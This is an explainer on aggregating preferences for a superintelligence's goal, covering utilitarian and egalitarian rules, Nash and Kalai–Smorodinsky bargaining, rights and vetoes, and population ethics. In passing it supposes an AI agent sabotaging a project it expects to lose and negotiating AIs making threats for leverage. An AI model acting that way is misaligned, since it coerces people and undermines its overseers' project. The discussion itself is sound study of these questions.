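Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how choices depend on whether a planner evaluates welfare before or after uncertainties resolve. If the timing must make no difference, and the planner never passes up an improvement for everyone, the rule has to be utilitarian. Under a weaker condition, where deciding early may help people but not hurt them, adding an independence condition leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Suppose the planner can either toss a coin to decide which of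 two people gets a prize worth 1, or give each person 0.45 for certain. Maximising the sum means choosing the prize both before and after the toss, by 1 to 0.9. Maximising the lowest expected utility means choosing the coin beforehand, by 0.5 to 0.45, but the certain option afterwards, because the loser of the toss would get 0.

Expected utilities can also hide a disaster. Fleurbaey imagines climate change that will either benefit high latitudes at the expense of low ones or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Both resulting distributions are much worse than the present one. But if everyone's chance of gaining balances their chance of losing, a rule based on expected utilities treats the change as harmless.

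Epstein and Segal address the problem of reneging by having the system score each option as it would have looked before the toss. After Ana wins, the scores still include the chance that the coin could have landed the other way and Ben would have received the prize. Letting Ana keep the prize then scores 1.41. Cancelling it gives Ana an expected 0.225 and Ben 0.725, which scores 1.33, and tossing again scores 1.37. The system therefore keeps to the result, and Ben has no further claim because he has already had his chance.

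The difficulty is deciding when the history begins. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nature has already held a lottery by assigning people their genes and circumstances, and asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that their approach is compatible with his view that a second lottery may add nothing, and that it does not specify a starting time. The starting time matters a great deal to a minority. If the history begins before birth, the system could treat every inherited disadvantage as the result of a fair lottery that the person lost. If it begins when the system starts, the same disadvantages count as reasons to help.

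Epstein and Segal also derive a particular formula. They assume that if two options are equally good for society, a 30–70 mixture of them is as good as a 70–30 mixture. They also assume that an even mixture is strictly better than either option when people disagree about which they prefer. With continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these assumptions require a quadratic function of expected utilities. A version that treats everyone alike, and whose ranking survives a change in the common unit, ranks options by

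(mean utility)² − K × (variance of utilities), with K = (1 − c)/(n + c − 1),

where n is the number of people and c is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At c = 1 it would become the plain sum.

This formula penalises inequality, but the penalty shrinks as the population grows, because K can't exceed 1/(n − 1). For 100 people, even the largest penalty leaves plan A ahead by 0.358 to 0.325, and 91 beneficiaries are still enough to justify ruining one person, just as under the sum. For eight billion people, the penalty is negligible. Epstein and Segal derived the formula to represent fair lotteries, which it does, but it would not protect a minority from a large population. Another quadratic rule adds up 2u − u² across people, where u is each person's utility. It favours B by 81.5 to 60 and requires 101 beneficiaries to justify ruining one person, but it needs a fixed utility scale,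 because 2u − u² starts to fall once u passes 1.

A defender of linear rules can avoid most of these complications. As Broome proposed, if having had a fair chance is valuable, we can count it as part of the outcome, so that losing a fair draw is better than being passed over. A sum can then favour tossing Diamond's coin once without favouring a second toss. This reply seems right about lotteries but is less convincing about the 40 people under plan A, who know who they are and never had a chance of being among the 60. A reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* asked why overruling a unanimous preference should be the decisive failure when each approach has its own. The answer depends partly on how often each failure would occur. A superintelligence would probably face many choices that help some people at others' expense, and choices on which everyone agrees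 may be rare.

### Wishes about other people's lives

The beneficiaries so far have wanted something for themselves, but some preferences concern other people. In Sen's example of Lewd and Prude, letting each man decide about his own reading conflicts with a preference they share, that Prude rather than Lewd read the book. Non-linear rules don't resolve this conflict. If each man's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0 for his best, middle and worst outcomes, the outcome in which Prude reads the book has the highest sum, the highest sum of square roots and the highest minimum. All three rules therefore require Prude to read a book he would rather not read.

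Hostile wishes are more dangerous. Suppose the person who falls from 0.9 to 0 does so only because the others enjoy watching her suffer. If there are eight billion spectators, maximizing the sum justifies her ruin when each gains slightly more than 0.00000000011. The square-root rule raises that figure only to about 0.00000000017. Leximin protects her as long as she would end up worse off than the spectators. But if one spectator is miserable at 0.1 and hates her, leximin would reduce her to just above 0.1 to make him very slightly happier.

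In a criticism of CEV, Thomas Cederborg argues that this danger is built into any system whose goal is to do what a group wants. A normalised sum gives each person one share of influence over everything and no special say over wishes aimed at her. Suppose one person in a thousand wants a heretic punished, and each of these eight million people cares about it only a millionth as much as about the gap between their own best and worst outcomes. Their wishes add up to 8, while the heretic's opposition counts for at most 1. Cederborg thinks a safe system must give each person meaningful influence over whether it adopts preferences that refer to her. Defenders of CEV reply that humanity's considered wishes might themselves include boundaries within which each person's values count for more, but the heretic's safety would then depend on the result of the extrapolation.

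The system could instead leave out hostile preferences. Harsanyi himself wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This would save the heretic if the system could identify such motives, but people who want to punish heretics often believe they are saving souls or protecting children. Prude isn't malicious either. A broader exclusion would drop every preference about other people's lives. That is easier to apply, and it also stops Ben's concern for Ana from counting her comfort several times, but it discards parents' wishes for their children. Neither exclusion helps Jones in the transmitter room, because the viewers only want to watch the match.

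### Rights and vetoes

A non-linear rule changes how many small gains justify ruining someone, but with billions of beneficiaries there are usually enough. A right removes certain plans before the system ranks the others. The simplest version is a floor. If no plan may push anyone below 0.3, the system discards plan A, which would leave Jones at 0, however large the audience is. A floor is also less demanding than leximin, because someone at 0.31 gets no special priority, so tiny gains to the worst off cannot justify impoverishing everyone else. However, a floor does not protect people from losses that leave them at or above it. If the system ranks the remaining plans by a sum, 61 small gains justify pushing someone from 0.9 to exactly 0.3.

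The specifier has to define the floor for each person, which requires comparing how well off different people are, though a rough comparison may do if the floor is something like freedom from constant pain. She also needs a separate rule for people who are below the floor whatever the system does. An absolute floor would forbid nearly everything, because almost any plan has some chance of ruining somebody. If the system ignores risks to each person below one in a million, a single plan could still ruin about 8,000 of eight billion people, and the system could divide a dangerous plan into steps that each fall below the limit.

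When everyone wants to gamble, rights have an advantage over non-linear rules because people can waive them. Ana and Ben can both accept the coin toss, and the loser will have agreed in advance to the result. A system that maximises the expected sum of square roots would refuse the toss even if both agreed to it. Lewd and Prude could also waive their rights by making a contract under which Prude reads the book. But consent protects people only if they understand what they are giving up, and a superintelligence would be very good at persuading them.

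A veto suits hostile wishes better than a floor does. The heretic could block the adoption of any wish to punish her, even a mild one that would leave her well above 0.3. The veto has to be narrow, because hardly any plan would survive if everyone could block plans that made them worse off. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gave the example of a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping a slave. Freeing the slave makes the kidnapper worse off, while continued slavery leaves the slave no worse off than before, so a rule against making anyone worse off would protect the kidnapper. A veto over wishes that refer to its holder works better here, because it lets the slave block the kidnapper's wish. This veto doesn't help Jones, who still needs the floor.

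## Bargaining from a fallback instead of comparing

A floor or a veto protects Ben only if the specifier can say where the floor lies or which plans Ben may block. Bargaining theory starts from each person's fallback if there is no agreement, which seems easier to find. A bargaining solution measures each person's gain over that fallback on that person's own scale, so the specifier never has to set λ.

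### Nash's product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He gave both people a utility of zero for not cooperating and let them agree on lotteries as well as on definite outcomes. Each person's unit stayed arbitrary, so changing it must not change the agreement. He added three conditions:

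- Efficiency: they don't settle on one outcome if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the available pairs of utilities look the same when the two people swap places, both get the same utility.
- Independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, it is still the agreement.

Only one solution meets them all. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

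where u_A and u_B are Ana's and Ben's utilities and d_A and d_B are their fallbacks. Nash's independence condition is not Arrow's. The product violates Arrow's condition, because the comparison of any two plans also depends on the fallback.

Suppose plan Z is the fallback. A lottery with probability p of W and 1 − p of X gives Ana an expected utility of 0.45 + 0.55p and Ben 1 − 0.5p. The product of these two numbers is highest, at 0.546, when p = 0.59, which gives Ana 0.775 and Ben 0.705. The product is 0.5 for W alone and 0.45 for X alone. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the three products become 5.46, 5 and 4.5, and the best p is still 0.59.

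The same example shows why the conditions lead to a product. Dividing Ana's utilities by 0.775 and Ben's by 0.705 makes the chosen lottery worth 1 to each of them. W then gives them 1.29 and 0.71, and X gives them 0.58 and 1.42. Both pairs add up to 2, and so does every lottery between them. If Ana and Ben could have any pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less, their options would be symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency they would agree on 1 each. That agreement is still available after we remove the options they don't really have, so independence requires them to keep it.

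Dividing by 0.775 and 0.705 is equivalent to setting λ to 1.1, the rate at which W and X tie in a weighted sum. The Nash solution therefore implies an exchange rate, but the rate comes from the available options, and nobody has to claim that it measures whose gain matters more. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but we can't tell from these numbers who got the better deal.

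Attitudes to risk do affect the result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the example of a pie divided between one person whose utility equals her share and another whose utility is the square root of his. The Nash solution gives her two thirds and him one third because he dislikes gambles more, which seems a poor reason to give him less.

### When a better plan leaves someone worse off

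Suppose the system finds a way to improve W for Ben, from 0.5 to 0.65, without making it worse for Ana. The Nash solution now picks the improved W for certain. Ben gets 0.65, which is less than the 0.705 he expected before the improvement.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence condition with monotonicity and derived a different solution. Monotonicity, as *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains it, requires that if one person's possible utilities stay the same while a second person can now get more at each of those levels, the second person does not end up with less. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get without pushing the other below the fallback. Ana and Ben could each gain at most 1, so the solution equalises their utilities.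 W gets a probability of 0.52 and each person expects 0.738. After the improvement to W, both expect 0.786.

No solution of this general kind satisfies both independence and monotonicity, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence. If a new rule forbids any lottery that gives Ben more than 0.8, the old agreement on 0.738 each is still available. But Ben's largest possible gain has fallen, so the solution moves to 0.824 for Ana and 0.66 for Ben. The Nash solution would not move. Kalai and Smorodinsky also considered only two-person problems, which is another drawback for a specifier with eight billion people.

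A third method, the egalitarian solution, maximises the smallest gain. For Ana and Ben, it gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's as long as both scales run from 0 to 1. But if we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, Ana's gain is always smaller and the egalitarian solution picks W. Because its answer depends on how the two scales compare, this method still needs λ.

### Power enters through the fallback

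The table shows what happens when one person's fallback changes while the plans stay the same. The entries are the probability of W, then Ana's and Ben's expected utilities.

| Ana's fallback | Ben's fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59: 0.775 and 0.705 | 0.52: 0.738 and 0.738 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.95: 0.975 and 0.523 | 0.65: 0.806 and 0.676 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1: 1 and 0.5 | 0.62: 0.792 and 0.689 |

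In the second row, Ana could do fairly well on her own, perhaps because she is rich. Under the Nash solution she gets almost everything she wants. In the third row, without an agreement, Ben would be worse off than under Z. He may be ill and need a cure that only the system can provide, or Ana may have threatened to hurt him. Neither formula distinguishes between these cases, and Ben gets less in both. Nash excluded threats by assuming that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, but people arguing over the goal of a superintelligence can affect one another in many ways.

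The dispute is now about the fallback instead of the units. The specifier no longer has to say how many of Ana's units one of Ben's is worth, but she has to say what fallback each of them is entitled to, and she may also have to say how much bargaining power each has. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems with an asymmetric Nash solution, in which each side's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its power. If Ana's exponent were twice Ben's, W would win outright even with Z as the fallback.

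### Three candidate fallbacks for a superintelligence

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* says that a designer must specify the fallback but usually leaves it implicit. Demski adds the more basic caution that the problem Nash solved isn't quite the problem of combining everyone's preferences. Eight billion people won't actually negotiate, so a designer who uses the Nash solution has to imagine the negotiation, including what would happen if it failed.

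The obvious fallback is the world without the superintelligence. If the system improves on that world for everyone, nobody has a reason to obstruct it. A reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* made this point, and noted that it could apply only to people with enough power to shut the project down. But nobody knows what the world would be like without the system. It might contain a rival's superintelligence, or a war. Using that world as the fallback would also preserve existing inequality. Suppose Ana owns nine units of some good and Ben owns one, the system can create ten more, and utility is proportional to what each person owns. The Nash solution splits the new units equally, so Ana ends up with 14 and Ben with 6.

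The product is also a problem when somebody can't gain. Nash considered only cases in which both people could. If one person in eight billion is so hostile to the system that nothing it does could leave him better off, no plan has a positive product. The specifier would have to leave him out and would need a rule for deciding who else to leave out.

A second fallback is an equal share of resources. In the example, Ana and Ben would each start from five units and end with ten. This removes the advantage of wealth, but equal resources don't give people equal prospects. Someone with a painful disease may need far more than an equal share to live well. The value of a share also depends on what other people do with theirs. If Ana's neighbours could spend their shares on weapons, her fallback would be bad however large her own share was. The specifier therefore has to attach rules to the shares,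 and those rules become part of the fallback.

A third fallback is to let a randomly chosen person's wishes prevail. Under a proposal from 2010, each person would have an AI with that person's utility function. At a fixed time, one of these AIs would be chosen at random to take control of the world. Until then, the AIs could negotiate and would have help enforcing their agreements. Everyone has the same formal chance of having their AI chosen, and if all the AIs reach an agreement, it no longer matters which one is chosen.

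The draw gives Ana and Ben an even chance of W or X, which is worth 0.725 to her and 0.75 to him. No lottery over the four plans is better for both, so their AIs would have nothing to negotiate. If a fifth plan gave each of them 0.8, both AIs would accept it.

With more people, the fallback may be frightening. If one person in a thousand would torture a heretic if he could, the heretic starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of torture and may have to make concessions to remove it. An AI could also threaten to do something terrible if it won the draw, just to gain leverage. One suggested remedy is to make each AI treat any outcome worse than the draw as exactly as bad as the draw, so that such threats don't affect it. This wouldn't protect the heretic from someone who sincerely wants to torture her, because that wish is already part of the draw. And an AI that treats bad and disastrous outcomes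 as equally bad would accept gambles that its owner should refuse.

People could also exaggerate their demands. Someone who wants six units of a good could build an AI that wants twelve and let it retreat to six in return for concessions elsewhere. Powerful people, who expect to do well without any agreement, would probably resist an equal draw.

### Paperclips, staples and a necessary lottery

The same reader gave a case in which protecting everyone's fallback conflicts with maximising expected utility. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. A second agent wants the same for staples. If they fight for control, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so each has a fallback of 0.3. Choosing either paperclips or staples for certain leaves one agent with 0. To leave neither worse off, the system must hold a lottery that gives each at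 least a 30 per cent chance of getting its way, and a fair coin is the natural choice.

But, as with the slice of pie, no expected-utility maximiser would prefer the coin to both of its results. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses such a coin to prove that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can come from a ranking that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Both solutions rank the coin above paperclips for certain. The coin gives a half chance of paperclips and a half chance of staples, while paperclips for certain amounts to two half chances of paperclips. Under the independence condition for gambles, the half chance they share can't affect the ranking, so staples must rank above paperclips. But both solutions also rank the coin above staples for certain, so by the same reasoning paperclips must rank above staples, which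 is a contradiction.

Another reader suggested that the two agents could agree to toss a coin and then build an expected-utility maximiser with the winner's goal. This works as an engineering fix, but the first reader objected that the resulting system would not embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents would have chosen the lottery themselves. The fix also depends on the agents not knowing the result too early. If the staples agent could predict from the design that it would lose, it would have a reason to sabotage the project.

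Peitler and Schlag prefer to keep the expected-utility conditions and change the bargaining solution. They divide each person's gain by the largest gain that person could get while leaving everyone at or above the fallback, and add the results. This is range normalisation limited to options that nobody would refuse. Plan V, which gave Ana −1 and doubled λ, would no longer matter, because she would do better under the fallback. For Ana and Ben, the method picks W by 1.5 to 1.45. In the paperclip case, it ranks every lottery from 30–70 to 70–30 as equally good. The fair coin is one of these lotteries but ranks no higher than the others, so anyone who thinks fairness requires an even split will find the method incomplete.

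### Geometric averages, parliaments and separate worlds

Scott Garrabrant accepts the conflict and gives up the independence condition for gambles in a series of essays that *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to restate in smaller steps. He would calculate each person's expected utility in the usual way, then take the geometric average across people by multiplying their expected utilities and taking a root. If each person's utility is set to zero at the fallback, maximizing this average gives the Nash solution for any number of people.

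Garrabrant's best argument concerns the choice between maximising the total and helping whoever is worst off. If each person has a zero point and some option puts everyone above theirs, utilities can be scaled so that the Nash outcome satisfies both rules. For Ana and Ben, these are the scales used in the proof above. Every lottery between W and X has a total of 2, so all of them maximise the total, and the lottery that gives each person 1 also has the highest minimum. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant also uses fairness to defend Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximise the geometric average of wealth. Gamblers usually defend it by its long-run results.

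The argument is attractive if we have no basis for comparing units, but less so if we do. If evidence about Ben's and Ana's minds showed that a plan would end years of agony for him and mildly inconvenience her, the product would not reflect how much larger his gain is than her loss, because it is designed not to depend on units. Garrabrant's method also needs a zero for each person, and weights if some people are to count more than others or might never exist.

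A moral parliament replaces the formula with a debate. Nick Bostrom suggested it for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates could also represent people instead of theories. Under majority voting, a bloc with 51 per cent of the seats doesn't need to bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord therefore propose that delegates negotiate as if an option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. A superintelligence's delegates would probably notice this and go back to ignoring minorities.

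The parliament doesn't need an exchange rate, but its results depend on its procedures. Somebody must decide who sets the agenda, how long the delegates may talk and which threats are forbidden. When a reader asked whether a parliament violates Harsanyi's premises, the LessWrong post's author guessed that it does, but found the proposal too imprecise to analyze mathematically.

In 2019 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed avoiding most of the bargaining by having a superintelligence give each person a separate simulated universe that fits that person's wishes. Ana could live in W and Ben in X, and each would have a utility of 1. This would work well for people who care mainly about their own experiences. But Prude wants the real Lewd not to read the book, and a simulated Lewd who obeys him wouldn't satisfy that wish. The paperclip and staple agents still couldn't each have 90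 per cent of the real universe. If the simulated inhabitants are conscious, they have preferences too, and a universe built for a sadist would be terrible for them. The simulations would also share hardware, so people would still have to divide the computing power and agree on who controls it.

### What people call the best compromise

Most arguments for sums or products rest on a philosopher's reaction to a few cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) described three equal-sized groups and three proposals from a local health department to ordinary people, and asked them which proposal was the best compromise. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cut it by $51 for each group. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.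 Other scenarios used waiting times, travel times or years of life.

The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 3,239 people who took a qualification test on reading the charts, only 646 passed. Each of four conditions had 102 participants. Participants in one condition saw only the numbers, while those in the other three also saw a chart whose areas represented the sum, a chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts. A participant guessing at random would match any given proposal a third of the time.

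| Share of answers in the main set of scenarios | With charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the product's proposal | 67 to 76% | 54% |
| Rules disagree: chose the sum's proposal | 11 to 18% | 17% |
| Rules agree: chose their shared proposal | 64 to 76% | 42% |

The preference for the product is large, and it held even when participants saw only the chart that favours the sum. Answers from participants who saw only numbers are harder to interpret, because most of them did not choose the proposal that both rules favoured when the rules agreed.

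It is less clear that people were doing anything like multiplying. In the scenario about medical costs, the product's proposal is also the equal one, and the word "compromise" may suggest equality. Moore and colleagues compared the product with two other rules that favour equality. Participants preferred the product to maximising the lowest outcome. They also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality whenever those two rules gave different proposals. But at two moderate settings of the penalty, the two rules always gave the same proposal, so we can't tell from the data which one fits participants' judgments better.

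Moore and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of rule matters by applying both rules to existing collections of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in about 1.5 per cent of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and in 0.7 per cent of a sample from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. The researchers treat these figures as rough because they depend heavily on how one turns the judgements into numbers.

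A specifier can use results like these to learn which agreements people would find reasonable, which matters if she needs their consent. The results can't show that the agreements are fair, and these participants were judging other people's gains with nothing of their own at stake. The participants also had no say over the fallback, which Moore and colleagues fixed for every scenario. If we measure the savings on medical visits from a starting point $100 worse for every group, the unequal proposal gives gains of $101, $201 and $201, the equal one gives $151 each, and the unequal one now has the larger product.

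## When the number and identity of people can change

A superintelligence could change which people exist. Suppose it could carry out a version of plan W that also creates a third person, Eve. Ana and Ben would do exactly as well as under W, and Eve's utility would be 0.2. Ana and Ben's preferences don't settle whether to create her, and under the original W she would never exist to have any preferences. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes a fixed population.

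At λ = 1, adding Eve's 0.2 raises the sum from 1.5 to 1.7, which seems to favour creating her. But this depends on where we put the zero. For a fixed group, moving the zero didn't affect the ranking of plans, because it changed every plan's sum by the same amount. Here it can affect the ranking, because Eve's utility is counted in only one of the two plans. If we lower all three people's utilities by 0.3, W scores 0.9 and the version with Eve scores 0.8.

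The specifier therefore needs a neutral level, the utility of a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. She also needs a common unit, to weigh Eve's life against gains and losses to Ana and Ben. She can't assume that the zero on Ana's and Ben's scales is the neutral level, because it marks plan Z, which could be a pleasant life or a terrible one. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, suggest that if utility is happiness, a neutral life is as good as one with no experiences. If utility represents preferences, she would have to ask people which lives they would choose over no life at all, and their answers might reflect religion or fear of death.

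Demski points out that a method for comparing utilities doesn't tell us whether to rank populations by total or average utility. He calls it a "type error" to treat that choice as a basic question for utilitarians, and he would instead ask what everyone collectively wants for the future. But somebody must decide who counts as "everyone", and the people included still have to compare populations.

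### The repugnant conclusion

From here on, zero is the neutral level and everyone's utility has the same unit. If 10 billion people each have a utility of 100, their total is 1 trillion. If 10 trillion people each have a utility of 0.2, their lives are barely worth living, but their total is 2 trillion, so a rule that adds utilities ranks the second population higher. For any population of excellent lives, the rule ranks some larger population of lives barely worth living above it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book made the problem famous, called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

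The curvature that protects minorities makes this worse. If we add square roots, the 10 billion people score 100 billion and the 10 trillion score about 4.5 trillion, so the larger population wins by about 45 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. It takes more than 5 trillion people at 0.2 to outrank the 10 billion under a plain sum, but only about 224 billion under the square-root rule.

Curvature has a similar effect when the system has a fixed stock of resources and can choose how many people share it. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) works out this case for a function whose curvature increases with a parameter η greater than 1. The total is highest when each person consumes η^(1/(η−1)) times the amount that makes a life neutral. At η = 2, everyone gets twice the neutral amount. At η = 10, everyone gets only 29 per cent more than the neutral amount, because giving each person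 more would add less to the total than creating another person.

A specifier who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion needs a rule that is non-linear in the number of people, and not only in their welfare. Multiplying utilities is non-linear in this way, but whether adding a person raises or lowers the product depends on the unit of utility. Under W, the product for Ana and Ben is 0.5, and including Eve lowers it to 0.1. If we multiply everyone's utilities by five, the product is 12.5 with or without her. If we multiply them by ten, including her raises it from 50 to 100. Taking the geometric average removes this dependence, but averages have other problems.

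### Rules that limit the value of numbers

The table shows five ways to score a population of n people. Each could first apply a curved function to the utilities uᵢ, as Asheim and Zuber's general versions do, but the untransformed utilities are enough to show the problems.

| Rule | Score | Worst implication |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Σuᵢ | Enough barely good lives outrank 10 billion excellent ones |
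| Average | (1/n)Σuᵢ | Creating a life of torment is an improvement if everyone else is worse off |
| Critical-level | Σ(uᵢ − c), with c above 0 | A world of torment can outrank a larger one where every life is worth living |
| Variable-value | f(n) × average utility, where f levels off | Adding people in torment can be better than adding happy people |
| Rank-discounted | Σβʳ(u₍ᵣ₎ − c), with β between 0 and 1 and the worst off ranked first | A few modestly good lives can cancel most of the value of billions of excellent ones |

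The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion, because an average of 0.2 is below an average of 100 however many people there are. But it also ranks one person at 101 above 10 billion people at 100. If everyone is at −100, creating somebody at −99 counts as an improvement under this rule, because it raises the average.

A critical-level rule counts a new life as an improvement only if its utility is above c. With c = 1, 10 trillion people at 0.2 score −8 trillion, while 10 billion people at −100 score only −1.01 trillion. The rule therefore ranks the world of torment higher. Philosophers call this the very sadistic conclusion, and Asheim and Zuber note that every critical level above neutral leads to it. The original problem also recurs for lives just above c, because 10 trillion people at 1.2 outrank 10 billion at 100.

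Variable-value rules behave like the total rule for small populations and like the average rule for large ones. A simple version multiplies average welfare by f(n) = Kn/(K + n), where n is the number of people and f(n) never reaches K. If K is 10 billion, 10 billion people at welfare 100 score 500 billion, and no number of people at 0.2 can score more than 2 billion. But if those 10 billion people already exist and the system must add either 90 billion people at 1 or a billion people at −100, the first option lowers the score to 99 billion and the second lowers it to only 429 billion. The rule therefore adds the people in torment, as the average rule would.

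A larger K makes such choices rarer but brings back the repugnant conclusion. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, tested two leading rules of this type against plausible estimates of how many people ever live and how well. They required that adding a good life count as an improvement in at least one very weak case, and found that both rules then became nearly the same as the total rule. For example, suppose 100 billion people have lived. For the simple version to count adding someone with 1 per cent of their average utility as an improvement, K must be about 10 trillion. Then 10 trillion people at 0.2 score 1 trillion, slightly more than the 999 billion for 10 billion people at 100.

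Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted rule applies the weights of the geometric Gini ordering to populations that can change in size. The weights add up to a finite number, so extra lives at 0.2 can contribute only a limited amount. They prove that the rule avoids both the repugnant and the very sadistic conclusion. Unlike the average rule, it never counts creating a life not worth living as an improvement.

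However, adding people can sharply lower the rule's score. With β = 0.9 and c = 0, 10 billion people at 100 score 900. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the score to about 9, because the newcomers take all the ranks that carry much weight. Adding a single person at −100 lowers it only to 720, so the rule ranks adding that person above adding the hundred whose lives are worth living. If β is closer to 1, more newcomers are needed to produce the effect. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that adding a life worth living can make a population worse under their rule, and note that such a life may increase inequality.

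### Why no rule avoids every bad result

In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications, which *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists informally. The ranking might imply the repugnant conclusion, or that adding a few tortured people is better than adding many happy ones. It might rank a population higher even though it is less equal and has lower total and average welfare, or even though everybody in it is worse off. It might imply that adding one group is bad but that adding a larger group whose members are worse off is better. Or it might imply that no number of excellent lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above neutral to just below it.

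Arrhenius also proved a simpler theorem with four conditions, which Eckersley states as follows:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any three levels of welfare. For any group at the highest level, there is a larger group at the lowest level such that moving everyone in both groups to the middle level would not make things worse.
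- Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Suppose the excellent population in the first condition is 10 billion people at 100. We raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 0.1. The result is no worse, by dominance addition. If we added enough people, we can then move everyone to 0.15 without making things worse, by inequality aversion. Raising everyone to 0.2 is an improvement, by egalitarian dominance. The huge population at 0.2 is therefore better than the original 10 billion at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

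The total rule violates the quality condition. The other four rules in the table violate dominance addition, because under them the loss from adding the huge group at 0.1 can outweigh everyone else's gain. The specifier can choose which condition to give up, but no complete, transitive ranking satisfies all four.

### Whether a rule has to avoid the repugnant conclusion

Spears and Budolfson argue that philosophers have been too quick to divide rules into those that imply the repugnant conclusion and those that don't. The usual definitions of that conclusion compare two populations that have nobody in common. In any real choice, some people are unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Suppose ten unaffected people have a welfare of −10, and the system can create either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The total rule creates the ten happy people. The average rule creates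 the 10,000, because adding them raises the average from −10 to about −0.01, while adding the ten happy people would raise it only to −0.5.

Spears and Budolfson prove that, once unaffected people are included, every complete ranking that treats people alike and meets two further conditions implies the very repugnant conclusion. This is a stronger claim than the repugnant conclusion because the many barely good lives come with any number of terrible ones. The first condition is that the effect of any fixed group on the overall evaluation fades as the rest of the population grows. The second can take either of two forms, such as ranking an equal population of good lives above an equal population of bad ones. Total, average and variable-value rules meet all these conditions.

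Critical-level and rank-discounted rules do not imply this version of the conclusion, so Spears and Budolfson broaden it again to include tiny gains for people who exist anyway. They then show that every plausible rule implies some version of it. They argue that avoiding the conclusion therefore can't help anyone choose between these rules.

The argument depends on whether the versions are equally bad. Spears and Budolfson think they are, because the presence of people whom a choice doesn't affect shouldn't make it any less repugnant. But under the total rule, enough barely good lives rank higher whatever the unaffected population is like, while under the average rule this happens only with certain unaffected populations, such as people in misery. A critic could treat the example as a reason to reject the average rule and still reject the total rule. The broadest version also resembles the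 case of Jones in the transmitter room, where tiny gains to many people justify severe harm to one, and whoever specifies the goal may already have included a floor to prevent that.

Spears and Budolfson also signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists. The signatories agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Some accept the conclusion, while others are unsure or think it makes no sense. They include Asheim, Zuber and Yew-Kwang Ng, who had all worked on rules designed to avoid the conclusion.

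Avoiding the repugnant conclusion can still count in a rule's favour without being a requirement. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, call avoiding it a well-established aim, although Cato signed the joint statement. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, defend their rule as a compromise between favouring enormous populations with barely good lives and favouring tiny populations with excellent ones.

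The Center for Reducing Suffering raises a different objection. If happiness can make up for suffering within a life, a life barely worth living might contain unbearable suffering and slightly more bliss. Ten trillion people at 0.2 could all have lives like that. Someone who objects to this version may mainly object to letting bliss make up for agony, and limiting how much value the number of people can add would not remove that objection.

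### Leaving some populations unranked

Eckersley takes the impossibility theorems as a reason not to give an AI system a complete ranking of populations when its decisions affect people's lives. Training the system on human judgements would not avoid the problem, because its human supervisors hold the same conflicting intuitions. He proposes that the system either leave some pairs unranked or assign probabilities to the possible rankings.

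In the four-step proof, the system cannot leave only one comparison open, because the other three would settle it by transitivity. At least two conditions must therefore hold only in the weak sense that the system never ranks the populations in the wrong order.

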